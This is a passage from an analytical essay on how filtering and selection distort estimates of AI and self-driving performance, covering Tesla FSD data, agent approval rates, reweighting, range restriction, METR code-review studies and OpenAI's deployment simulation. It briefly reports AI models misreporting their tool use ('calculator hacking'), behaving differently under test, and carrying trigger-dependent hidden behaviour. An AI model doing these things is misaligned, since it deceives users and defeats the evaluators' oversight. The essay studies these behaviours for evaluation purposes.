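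Tesla partly addresses the problem by testing FSD on fixed routes in six European cities, so the driver does not choose which streets it handles. It counted over 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights, roundabouts and crosswalks, and reports a pass rate above 99% with no safety-critical events. The lowest pass rate it highlights is 98.9%, for roundabouts, which means roughly 77 failures in 6,974 tests. Tesla also breaks down the results by weather and time of day, which makes this a better test of competence than the fleet data. But the company chose the routes, and FSD still requires a driver's supervision, so the tests can't show how the car would have performed unsupervised.

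The dossier's other European evidence is weaker than it looks. The company's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles with FSD and had no collisions "due to" the system's performance, whereas the fleet statistics count collisions regardless of fault. Even manually driven Teslas, at their North American rate, would be expected to have only 0.4 major collisions over that distance.

### Koopman's objections and the senators' letter

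In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, examined Tesla's November 2025 safety report. He wrote that "we can conclude nothing useful" from it about FSD's safety in practice.

He starts with the baseline. Tesla claimed about 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million. But an owner deciding whether to turn FSD on already has a new Tesla with emergency braking, and such cars went 5 million miles between major collisions when people drove them. Against that baseline, the ratio is only 1.8. These appear to be highway figures, since 1.5 million was Tesla's highway average for the US. With the October 2026 figures for all roads, the ratio of FSD to manual driving is about 3.0, so the gap is not small on Tesla's numbers, whatever its cause.

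Koopman also argues that FSD gets credit for easy miles. He cites reports that it turns off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers as well. When that happens, the hard miles count as manual driving. FSD users may also differ from other drivers. He divides 6.4 billion FSD miles by about 2.9 million equipped US cars and gets some 2,200 miles per car over its lifetime, which suggests that many owners use FSD rarely or not at all. Those who pay for it may be older, or live in places with better roads.

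Another objection is that the five-second window is too short. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asks companies to report crashes in which a system like FSD was on at any point in the 30 seconds before. A driver who takes over from a car that is already in trouble may crash more than five seconds later. The short window probably makes FSD look safer than it is, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. FSD's rate of major collisions would match the manual rate only if about 3,100 more had happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD was last on, which is two for every one that Tesla counted.

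Other points on Koopman's list matter less for the comparison within Tesla's fleet. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, but this can also happen in manual driving, so it would favour FSD only if FSD crashes were more likely to go unreported. He also finds that Tesla's highway figures differ from federal ones by a factor of 5.7. However, he compares the ratio of airbag collisions on and off highways with the ratio of deaths on rural and urban roads, and these need not agree.

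In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They drew on a Reuters investigation and on Koopman, so the letter does not independently confirm his points. Their clearest new point is that Tesla counts collisions in its own cars that set off an airbag or similar device, while its US average counts vehicles in crashes after which at least one car was towed. The second category is broader, and federal data on airbag crashes exist. Tesla says it chose the towing data as the closest match for its own definition of a major collision.

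The senators want NHTSA to make companies report their mileage, fleet size, road types and operating conditions, and the methods behind any public safety claim. They also want reports of incidents short of a crash, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. These reports would make the comparison between FSD and manual driving much fairer. But the senators' list does not mention takeovers, so even full compliance would not show what FSD would do without a driver.

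### Robotaxis in Austin

The obvious way to find out how a supervised system performs on its own is to remove the driver. Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, and by February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. The Next Web treats these figures as the record of a driverless fleet and says the crash rate is about four times worse than the human average Tesla cites.

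Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, notes that a trained monitor rode in the front passenger seat of the cars during the first nine crashes, between July and November 2025. The next five happened in December and January, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, and Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, dates the first crash without one to May. ArenaEV points out that Tesla has not released any data on how often the monitors took control to prevent a crash. The early figures therefore have the same gap as the data on private owners, and nobody can calculate even a worst-case bound without that number.

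Since then, Tesla has gathered some driverless mileage in Austin and elsewhere. In July 2026 its head of AI claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That claim leaves out any incidents Tesla did not consider notable. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts three driverless crashes a month in the federal reports from May to July, so there had been six by the end of June. The fleet passed a million miles by early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Motorhead puts the total through September at nearly two million miles, with 24 crashes, one of which put somebody in hospital.

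That is about one crash every 80,000 miles. The newsletter stresses that crashes surged in August and September, when there were 15, but mileage grew faster. On these figures, the fleet had one crash per 42,000 miles up to late July and one per roughly 100,000 miles afterwards. The numbers are small and the mileage and crash dates do not quite match, so this is weak evidence of improvement, but it is not evidence of decline.

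The 24 crashes also don't show that the cars are worse than people. In the insurers' study, an ordinary driver might have reported only 159 of the 736 federally reported incidents to the police. If the same share applied here, Tesla would have about 5 reportable crashes in two million miles, or 2.6 per million, compared with the study's 4.06 for human drivers. But that share comes from other companies' cars. Tesla's record is also less than a hundredth as long as Waymo's driverless record, and with so few crashes, its true rate could easily be higher than the human rate.

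People are also still part of the system. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, three of them since the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own. Removing the remote operators too might leave more cars stuck in the road rather than cause more collisions, and a crash rate would not count the stuck cars.

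### Agents whose users approve the actions

People who use AI agents make the same two choices that complicate Tesla's data. They decide which tasks to hand over, as drivers decide when to turn on FSD, and they approve or refuse the agent's proposed actions. Many coding agents need the user's approval to run a command or change a file, but users can switch to automatic approval.

Anthropic studied this behaviour in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using data from its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to check less beforehand and watch for trouble instead, as drivers do with FSD.

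Rising automatic approval shows that people are willing to give the agent more freedom, and it could produce better data, because each action that nobody blocks has an outcome that somebody could record. But it does not show that the agent has become safer. Users may turn on automatic approval for routine work or on a computer where mistakes would do little harm, and go back to checking each step when a mistake could do serious harm. A low rate of harm in automatic sessions would then reflect the users' caution as well as the agent's ability.

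The share can double without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them approve everything automatically. If 50 of the 80 cautious users give up on it and everyone else stays, 20 of the remaining 50 use automatic approval, which is 40%. This is the healthy worker effect again. A study would have to follow the same people from their first session, including those who quit, to rule it out.

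Users who approve actions by hand may not be supervising carefully. In a 2026 post on a mode in which software screens the agent's actions, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. If they read each request carefully, the refused 7% may include most of the dangerous ones, and the worst-case bounds on the agent's unsupervised harm rate would be seven percentage points apart. If they mostly clicked "yes" without reading, the approved actions are close to a record of the agent working alone, but the users may also have missed some of the harm. The approval rate can't distinguish these cases, but an auditor could do so by slipping a few simulated requests for plainly harmful actions into the queue and counting how many the users refuse.

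## Correcting the estimate for a different mix of cases

An assessor who knows a system's failure rate on each type of case still needs to know how often each type will come up. A test rarely has the same mix as real use, and the overall failure rate depends on the mix, as with spectrum bias in medical tests. Reweighting corrects for this by replacing the test's mix with the expected one:

failure rate in use = sum, over all types of case, of (the type's share of real use × its measured failure rate)

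Suppose a system fails 1 of 900 routine tests (0.11%) and 2 of 100 hard ones (2%), for a raw failure rate of 0.3%. If 40% of cases in real use are hard, the estimated failure rate is 0.6 × 0.11% + 0.4 × 2%, or 0.87%, almost three times the raw rate. This calculation counts each hard test as four tests and each routine one as two-thirds of a test. Waymo weights its human benchmark by location in the same way.

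The corrected figure is much less certain than it looks, because two failures in 100 hard cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7% (the 95% interval). Even if the routine rate is exactly right, the failure rate in use could be from about 0.15% to 2.9%. The raw rate has a narrower interval, 0.06% to 0.87%, but it applies to a different mix of cases from the one the system will handle in use.

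Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the hard cases, because the developer ran so few of them. If the same total number of tests had been split into 740 hard and 260 routine, the standard error of the corrected figure would have been about 0.24 percentage points instead of 0.56. A developer who knows the likely mix in advance can divide the tests accordingly.

### Where the shares come from

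The shares are estimates too. If hard cases make up 20% of real use, the failure rate in the example is 0.49%, and if they make up 60%, it is 1.24%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks weight tasks based on deployment rather than equally. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly weights four sets of questions, with 40% on school mathematics and 10% on a test of truthfulness. It presents these weights as an illustration and repeats the calculation with others, because the best choice of model and settings depends on the weights. Anyone who publishes a reweighted score should also repeat the calculation with other weights.

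Existing benchmarks differ greatly from the mix of work that people do. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) cites an estimate that mathematics and coding receive 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. Records of how people use AI today are also a biased source of weights, because users have already filtered the tasks. The paper estimates that people make little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks on which current models could save workers substantial time. The current mix of use may therefore be wrong for a company that plans to use AI more widely.

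### Cases that nobody tested

Reweighting cannot correct for a type of case that is missing from the test. Suppose 5% of real use is of a type that nobody tested, and the other 95% has the same 60/40 mix as before. The tested types contribute 0.95 × 0.87%, or 0.82%, to the overall failure rate. The untested type adds nothing if the system never fails on it and 5 percentage points if it always does. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.82% to 5.82%. These are worst-case bounds, like those for blocked actions, and only new tests can narrow them. Including the uncertainty about the hard cases widens the range to about 0.15% to 7.7%.

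Gaps can be much larger than 5%. Wan and colleagues searched about 4.5 million public conversations with chatbots for examples of 2,087 work activities in the US economy, and found at least 50 usable requests for only 143 of them. They estimate that a search costing 300 times as much would have raised this to about 800. They filled the gaps with invented requests. For 20 activities with both real and invented requests, they ranked ten models on each kind, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.67. Invented cases therefore help, but they don't fully replace real ones.

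### When the types are not the same in use

The formula assumes that the failure rate for each type of case is the same in the test and in use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls assumptions of this kind "generalization conditions" and argues that nobody can infer a model's expected errors from a benchmark score without them.

The assumption often fails because cases with the same label can differ greatly. A long but well-defined bug fix and a vague request from a customer who changes his mind can both count as hard. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmarks can only approximate the messiness of real tasks, and that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. Both problems would make the real failure rate on hard cases higher than the measured 2%.

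A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity to judge whether a prompt looked more like a test or like real use. It classed 14.8% of the original test prompts as resembling real use, compared with 26.4% after targeted rewriting and 15.1% after random rewording. The classifier's success does not show that the model acts on the difference, but if it does, reweighting its failure rate in the test will not give a reliable estimate for real use.

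Screening by outcome also breaks the assumption that the hard tasks in the test represent the hard tasks users will bring. If developers removed hard tasks because the model kept failing them, the remaining ones are easier than those users will bring, and giving them more weight does not correct for the removed failures.

### What transportability adds

Statisticians have reweighted results for over a century. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) works out when this is legitimate. It calls a result transportable if researchers can adjust it to calculate the effect in a different population. In the main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the effects, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers who are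 that age.

Suppose that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Skills don't change how anyone responds to the treatment, but they are correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire those skills younger and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies as it stands, and reweighting by skill would bias it. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The data on skills could be identical in both situations, so the researchers have to know why skills differ between the cities.

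The same mistake is possible in AI testing. Suppose the developer in the 1,000-test example had sorted requests by length, and that in the test every hard request was long and every routine one was short. In use, 40% of requests are long. If they are long because they are hard, the right estimate is 0.87%. But if users are pasting in whole documents and still only 10% of requests are hard, the right estimate is the raw 0.3%. The developer can't tell which estimate is right from the number of long requests alone.

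In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the treatment itself changes the trait, such as a patient's cholesterol. The analyst then has to use the shares of patients who will be at each cholesterol level once they take the drug. For an AI agent, the number of steps in a job is a trait of this kind, because an agent that makes mistakes needs extra steps to repair them. A company therefore can't assume that the share of long jobs in its human staff's records will hold for the agent.

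In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, the analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Mathematical rules then determine whether the result carries over, which formula to use and which traits to measure. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over. In the simplest case, reweighting by type works if none of the marked differences can affect the outcome among cases of the same type.

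The diagram has to come from knowledge of the subject, and a wrong diagram will give a wrong answer. But other people can see its assumptions and challenge them. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", which fairly describes many AI evaluations that list their limitations and then report a single score. Their paper deals with natural differences between populations. Differences caused by how the sample was drawn, including those created by most filters in AI testing, need an extension that they leave to other work.

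### Why scores predict less among the best systems

Reweighting corrects an average, but screening also distorts correlations. For anyone who chooses a system by its score, the most important of these is the correlation between the score and later performance. Systems already chosen for high scores have similar scores, so other differences between them account for more of the variation in performance. Statisticians call this range restriction.

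Universities have the same difficulty with entrance tests, because they never see how rejected applicants would have done. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores had a correlation of 0.57 with success in their studies. Among the top 20%, admitted on a combination of test scores and school grades, the correlation was only 0.37. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, found in similar simulations that the observed correlations depended as much on how the university selected students as on what made applicants succeed.

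The usual remedy is a formula by the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

r' = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation among the selected systems, r' is the estimated correlation in the full pool, and k is the standard deviation of scores in the full pool divided by the standard deviation among the selected systems. With r = 0.3 and k = 2, r' = 0.6 / √1.27 ≈ 0.53.

The reasoning is easier to follow in terms of variance, the square of the spread. A correlation of 0.3 means that scores explain 9% of the variance in performance among the selected systems and leave 91% unexplained. Doubling the spread of scores quadruples the explained part from 9 to 36, while the unexplained part stays at 91. Scores then explain 36 parts in 127, or 28%, so the correlation rises to the square root of 0.28, which is 0.53.

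The correlation an assessor needs depends on the decision. The corrected figure, 0.53, helps show whether the benchmark measures anything useful across all systems. A buyer choosing between five leading models should use 0.3, because those models all belong to the restricted group. Quoting 0.53 to that buyer would be misleading, even though the calculation is correct.

The formula assumes that performance rises with the score along a straight line and that the scatter around that line is equally wide everywhere (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016, *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*). Both assumptions are likely to fail on a benchmark where the best models approach 100%, because large differences in ability near the top produce small differences in score.

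The formula also assumes that selection used the score alone. When Zimmermann and colleagues selected on test scores and grades together, its estimates were 0.10 too low on average, even after they had adjusted for grades. A second formula by Thorndike, which allows for selection on a combined measure, was only 0.01 too low. But the analyst must know that measure, and AI models become leading models for a mixture of reasons, including price and publicity. The spread in the full pool may also be unknown. According to *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, none of the studies in one large database of job tests recorded it, so researchers had to estimate it. For pass-or-fail outcomes, Pfaffel and colleagues got more accurate estimates by filling in the missing outcomes many times with plausible values and averaging the results.

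Researchers disagree about how much to trust these corrections. Pfaffel and colleagues cite evidence that corrected correlations are usually closer to the truth than uncorrected ones, even when the assumptions are somewhat wrong. *Predictive validities* (2009) argues that the results can't be trusted until the assumptions are tested, and notes that testing companies seem more willing to apply corrections that raise their figures than ones that lower them. It suggests admitting a random sample of applicants whatever their scores. Universities have good reasons not to do this, but AI developers can easily do the equivalent, because a rejected checkpoint stays on the company's servers and can attempt the same work as the released one. Developers who test rejected checkpoints this way can measure the correlation across the full range and don't need Thorndike's formula.

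Correcting the estimate does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. If the correlation of 0.3 came from ten models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.78. After the correction, the interval would run from −0.66 to 0.93.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence about leading models mostly compares one test with another, which is easier than comparing a test with real work. Across a wide range of models, scores on different tests agree well enough that the research organisation Epoch AI combined benchmarks into a single index of capability. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models between scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But predicting one model's science score from its coding score left a margin of 16 points either way, which is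 wide enough to cover most of the differences a buyer would care about.

Narrower comparisons give less stable answers. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents can do research on the inner workings of language models. Its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with a general index of model intelligence, which the paper calls strong. But it compared only four models, and two random rankings of four models would agree at least that well one time in six. The correlation was 0.4 on two parts of the benchmark.

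Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether a single general index is enough to predict scores on benchmarks of economically useful work. Several separate factors predicted the scores better than the index with linear methods, but the index did better with methods based on decision trees. The linear methods fitted best, which gives some reason to think that a single ranking loses useful information.

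*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) covers a competition for AI agents that handle industrial maintenance. It compares each team's best public score with its score on hidden scenarios involving unfamiliar equipment. In the planning track (20 teams), the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.69, but the average score fell by 11 points on the hidden scenarios. In the execution track (13 teams), the correlation was −0.13. The public leader there dropped from 73% to 45%, while two teams with public scores of 45% rose to 64%.

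Thirteen teams are too few to support the conclusion by Patel and his co-authors that public execution scores carry no information about hidden performance. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), gives an interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation and calls the result "suggestive only". Each phase had just 11 scenarios, so one scenario was worth nine points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores between them. Range restriction probably weakened the correlation further, because every team used the same model, Llama-3-70B, and the organisers kept only each team's best entry. The result is therefore weak evidence about differences between leading models. It also doesn't measure performance on real work, because the hidden scenarios were still a test.

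The follow-up paper proposes ranking systems partly by how well their position on one set of tasks predicts their position on another. It also cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A buyer whose work resembles one of those benchmarks can learn something from results on the others, but how much depends heavily on which ones.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of realistic office and freelance tasks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole job. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. Large differences in score probably indicate differences in usefulness for real work, but small differences between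 leading models may mean very little.

### Sensitivity analysis

When test and use may differ in ways that nobody measured, an analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large the difference would have to be to change the decision. In the 1,000-test example, the analyst could suppose that the true failure rates in use are some multiple of the measured ones, for both routine and hard cases, and find the multiple at which the decision changes.

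| Failure rates in use, compared with the test | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.87% |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.3% |
| Twice as high | 1.7% |
| Three times as high | 2.6% |
| Five times as high | 4.3% |

If the operator can tolerate a failure rate of 1%, a hidden difference of 15% is enough to make the system unacceptable. If the limit is 5%, the rates would have to be almost six times as high.

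The measured differences help in judging whether such a difference is plausible. Hard cases failed 18 times as often as routine ones, so another trait with even a small part of that influence could easily raise the failure rate by 15%. For the rate to rise sixfold, the developers would have to have missed a trait almost as important as difficulty. Mansouri's limit on the odds of hidden outcomes is a more formal version of the same idea.

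An analyst can correct the estimate if the records explain why some outcomes are missing. Suppose a reviewer approves a quarter of an agent's database changes of a given kind, choosing them based only on information in the records. Each approved change can then count as four. This is inverse-probability weighting, which Liu and colleagues use when they want a single estimate instead of bounds. The method requires every kind of case to have had some chance of approval, because weighting can't make up for a kind that the reviewer always blocked.

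The table matches each filter with a method and gives the condition on which the answer depends.

| What the filter did | Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the mix, but left some of every type | Reweighting by type | Each type fails equally often in test and use |
| Changed the mix of a trait that only goes along with difficulty | A transport formula from a causal diagram | The diagram includes every important difference |
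| Hid some outcomes for reasons in the records | Inverse-probability weighting | Every kind of case had a chance of being seen |
| Kept only high scorers | Testing the rejected systems, or Thorndike's formula if that is impossible | For the formula, a straight-line relationship, even scatter and selection on the score alone |
| Removed a whole type of case | Worst-case bounds, then new tests | The type's share of real use is known |
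| Left differences that nobody measured | Sensitivity analysis | The analyst can defend a limit on their size |
| Picked the luckiest of many versions | A fresh held-out test | The result plays no part in choosing the version |

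## Testing outside the screened conditions

When a filter has removed a whole type of case, no correction can supply the missing outcomes, so evaluators have to run new tests. These take time and money, so it usually makes sense to start with the cases the filters removed, then test those common in the target conditions, and then look for rare cases with severe consequences.

Testers start with the removed cases because even a few tests of them reduce the uncertainty a lot. In the earlier example, 5% of real use was untested, which left 5 percentage points of doubt about the overall failure rate. If the system passes 100 tests of those cases without a failure, its failure rate on them is probably below 3%, so they probably add no more than about 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate. Adding 100 routine tests to the developer's existing 900 would hardly change the estimate. Testers can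 find the removed cases in the list of exclusions, which may include tasks engineers dropped, actions a reviewer blocked and unreadable photographs.

Common cases are the next to test because even a low failure rate on them adds up to many failures. Rare cases can matter just as much. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses and costs $1 million adds $10 to the average cost of a use, the same as a failure that happens once in 100 uses and costs $1,000. A random sample of ordinary use will seldom include rare cases, so testers have to look for them deliberately.

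### Code that passes its tests

The scoring method can also be a filter, because an automatic score leaves out every aspect of the work that a program can't check. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares automatic scores with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. It then ran the human developers' unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right results. The agent, which never saw these tests, passed all of them on 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

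METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand to judge whether the project could merge each one into its code without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed every unit test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one did not properly do what the task asked.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a submission, or 26 minutes if it had passed the unit tests. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the time people had needed for the whole task, so the agent's work had some value. But these are rough guesses by METR's staff, who did not maintain the projects.

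The sample is also very small. With no successes among four submissions, the true share of test-passing work that is ready to merge could still be as high as 53%. METR had also chosen only tasks with good unit tests, which it notes may be more clearly defined than most. If so, the agent might do worse on ordinary tasks. But both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and formatting, so a small company might have accepted some of the submissions.

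In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests.

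Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. On average, acceptance rates were 24 points below the automatic scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. The adjustment is reasonable if reviewers are as inconsistent about AI-written code as they are about human-written code.

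The maintainers mostly saw changes that had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted all the others as rejections. To check this additional filter, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid change for only one task, though with so few tasks the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write unit tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions to the same problem. Automatic scoring can therefore err in either direction, but in METR's sample it passed unacceptable work much more often than it failed acceptable work.

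The human solutions averaged over 500 lines in the first METR study and about 17 in the second, which may be why reviewers accepted nothing in the first and about half in the second. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the second study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. Automatic scores rose faster than acceptance rates across the five models, but METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference was not statistically significant among models that had been the best of their time.

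### Work that benchmarks leave out

The second group of new tests should cover whatever is common in the target conditions. For most employers, published benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests because they concentrate on a few kinds of work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to types of work. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

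The largest group of tasks by far was in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. The table shows three fields that benchmarks hardly include, even though people in them do most of their work on computers.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

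Benchmarks also test a narrow range of skills. Most effort goes into two, getting information and working with computers. Benchmarks largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

A bigger benchmark does not necessarily cover more kinds of work. The 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, the full set from which SWE-bench Verified comes, match 13% of the job categories, while the 220 office tasks in GDPval match 48%. All 43 benchmarks together match 56.5%, and even this overstates coverage, because a category counts if a single task matches it.

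Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check. This is the same filter as in METR's studies, but here it removes whole occupations. Wang and colleagues expect management and legal work to be difficult for agents in other ways, because the goals are often ambiguous and mistakes may take a long time to appear. If they are right, existing benchmark scores overstate how useful agents are for these jobs, but confirming this would require the missing tests.

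A law firm can get more relevant evidence by testing the agent on a random sample of the firm's own recent work and having its lawyers judge the results. The sample should include work that nobody thought suitable for AI, or it will have the same bias as records of how people already use AI. The firm should also hide from the lawyers which documents came from the agent, as METR did with its maintainers.

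### Replaying real conversations

An AI company has a much larger supply of realistic cases in its records of what people asked its previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method that OpenAI uses to estimate from these records how often a new model will misbehave.

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
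2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for an AI grader, and use it to count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The fifth step makes this a forecast that can turn out to be wrong, unlike most safety tests. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 released between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 categories, including sexual content and deceiving users about which tools the model had used. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although the method included an improvement made after the model's release.

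The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. The sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the coding product Codex, access by outside software, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore cover only this part of ChatGPT's traffic. A company that gave the model long documents and access to its systems would be using it in ways the sample left out.

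When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the categories where it could be compared with an older OpenAI test, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%. The older test used prompts that had caused trouble before, which help show how badly a model can behave but do not represent ordinary use. The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

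Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same as for the previous model, but the two did about equally well overall. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Its result in the categories that changed more is encouraging, but those categories were selected by outcome. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly in those that did. The simulation is probably most useful as a warning that something may have changed, which the developer can then investigate.

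The biggest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The rates still differed from those in real use, so most of the largest errors came from the artificial environment, not from the choice of conversations. In a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

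The researchers have tested their search for new kinds of misbehaviour on only one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. They found in retrospect that the search would have caught it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the search would find a rarer behaviour.

Tool use is harder to replay than conversation because an agent may make hundreds of calls to other software, each of which depends on the state of files and websites at the time. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it a copy of the original code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to some services. They showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources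 and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, drawn from traffic for which the company had a full copy of the code. It is good evidence that realistic simulation is possible for that kind of work, but weaker evidence for agents that deal with customers or move money.

A more basic weakness is that the old conversations leave out new kinds of requests that a better model will attract, because people don't ask a model to do things they know it can't do. Users have screened the tasks, as METR's developers did when they held tasks back. The bigger the improvement, the less the old conversations will resemble the ones people have with the new model.

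Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, they could still predict which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, so an independent assessor could use it as a rough check on a company's claims.

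### Failures that are too rare to sample

The third group of tests concerns rare, severe failures, which replaying ordinary use will seldom find. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a one in ten chance of including it.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly this can mislead a tester in black-box testing, where the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. He assumes a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain inputs, called triggers, which are rare in the tests but may be common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that testers hardly ever drove in snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows often.

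His main result is a lower limit on the error of any method of estimating the risk in use from random tests:

average error in the worst case ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Here ε is the share of triggers in the tests, δ is their share in real use, L is the difference in expected harm between trigger and ordinary inputs, and m is the number of tests. The last factor, (1 − ε)^m, is the chance that no test includes a trigger.

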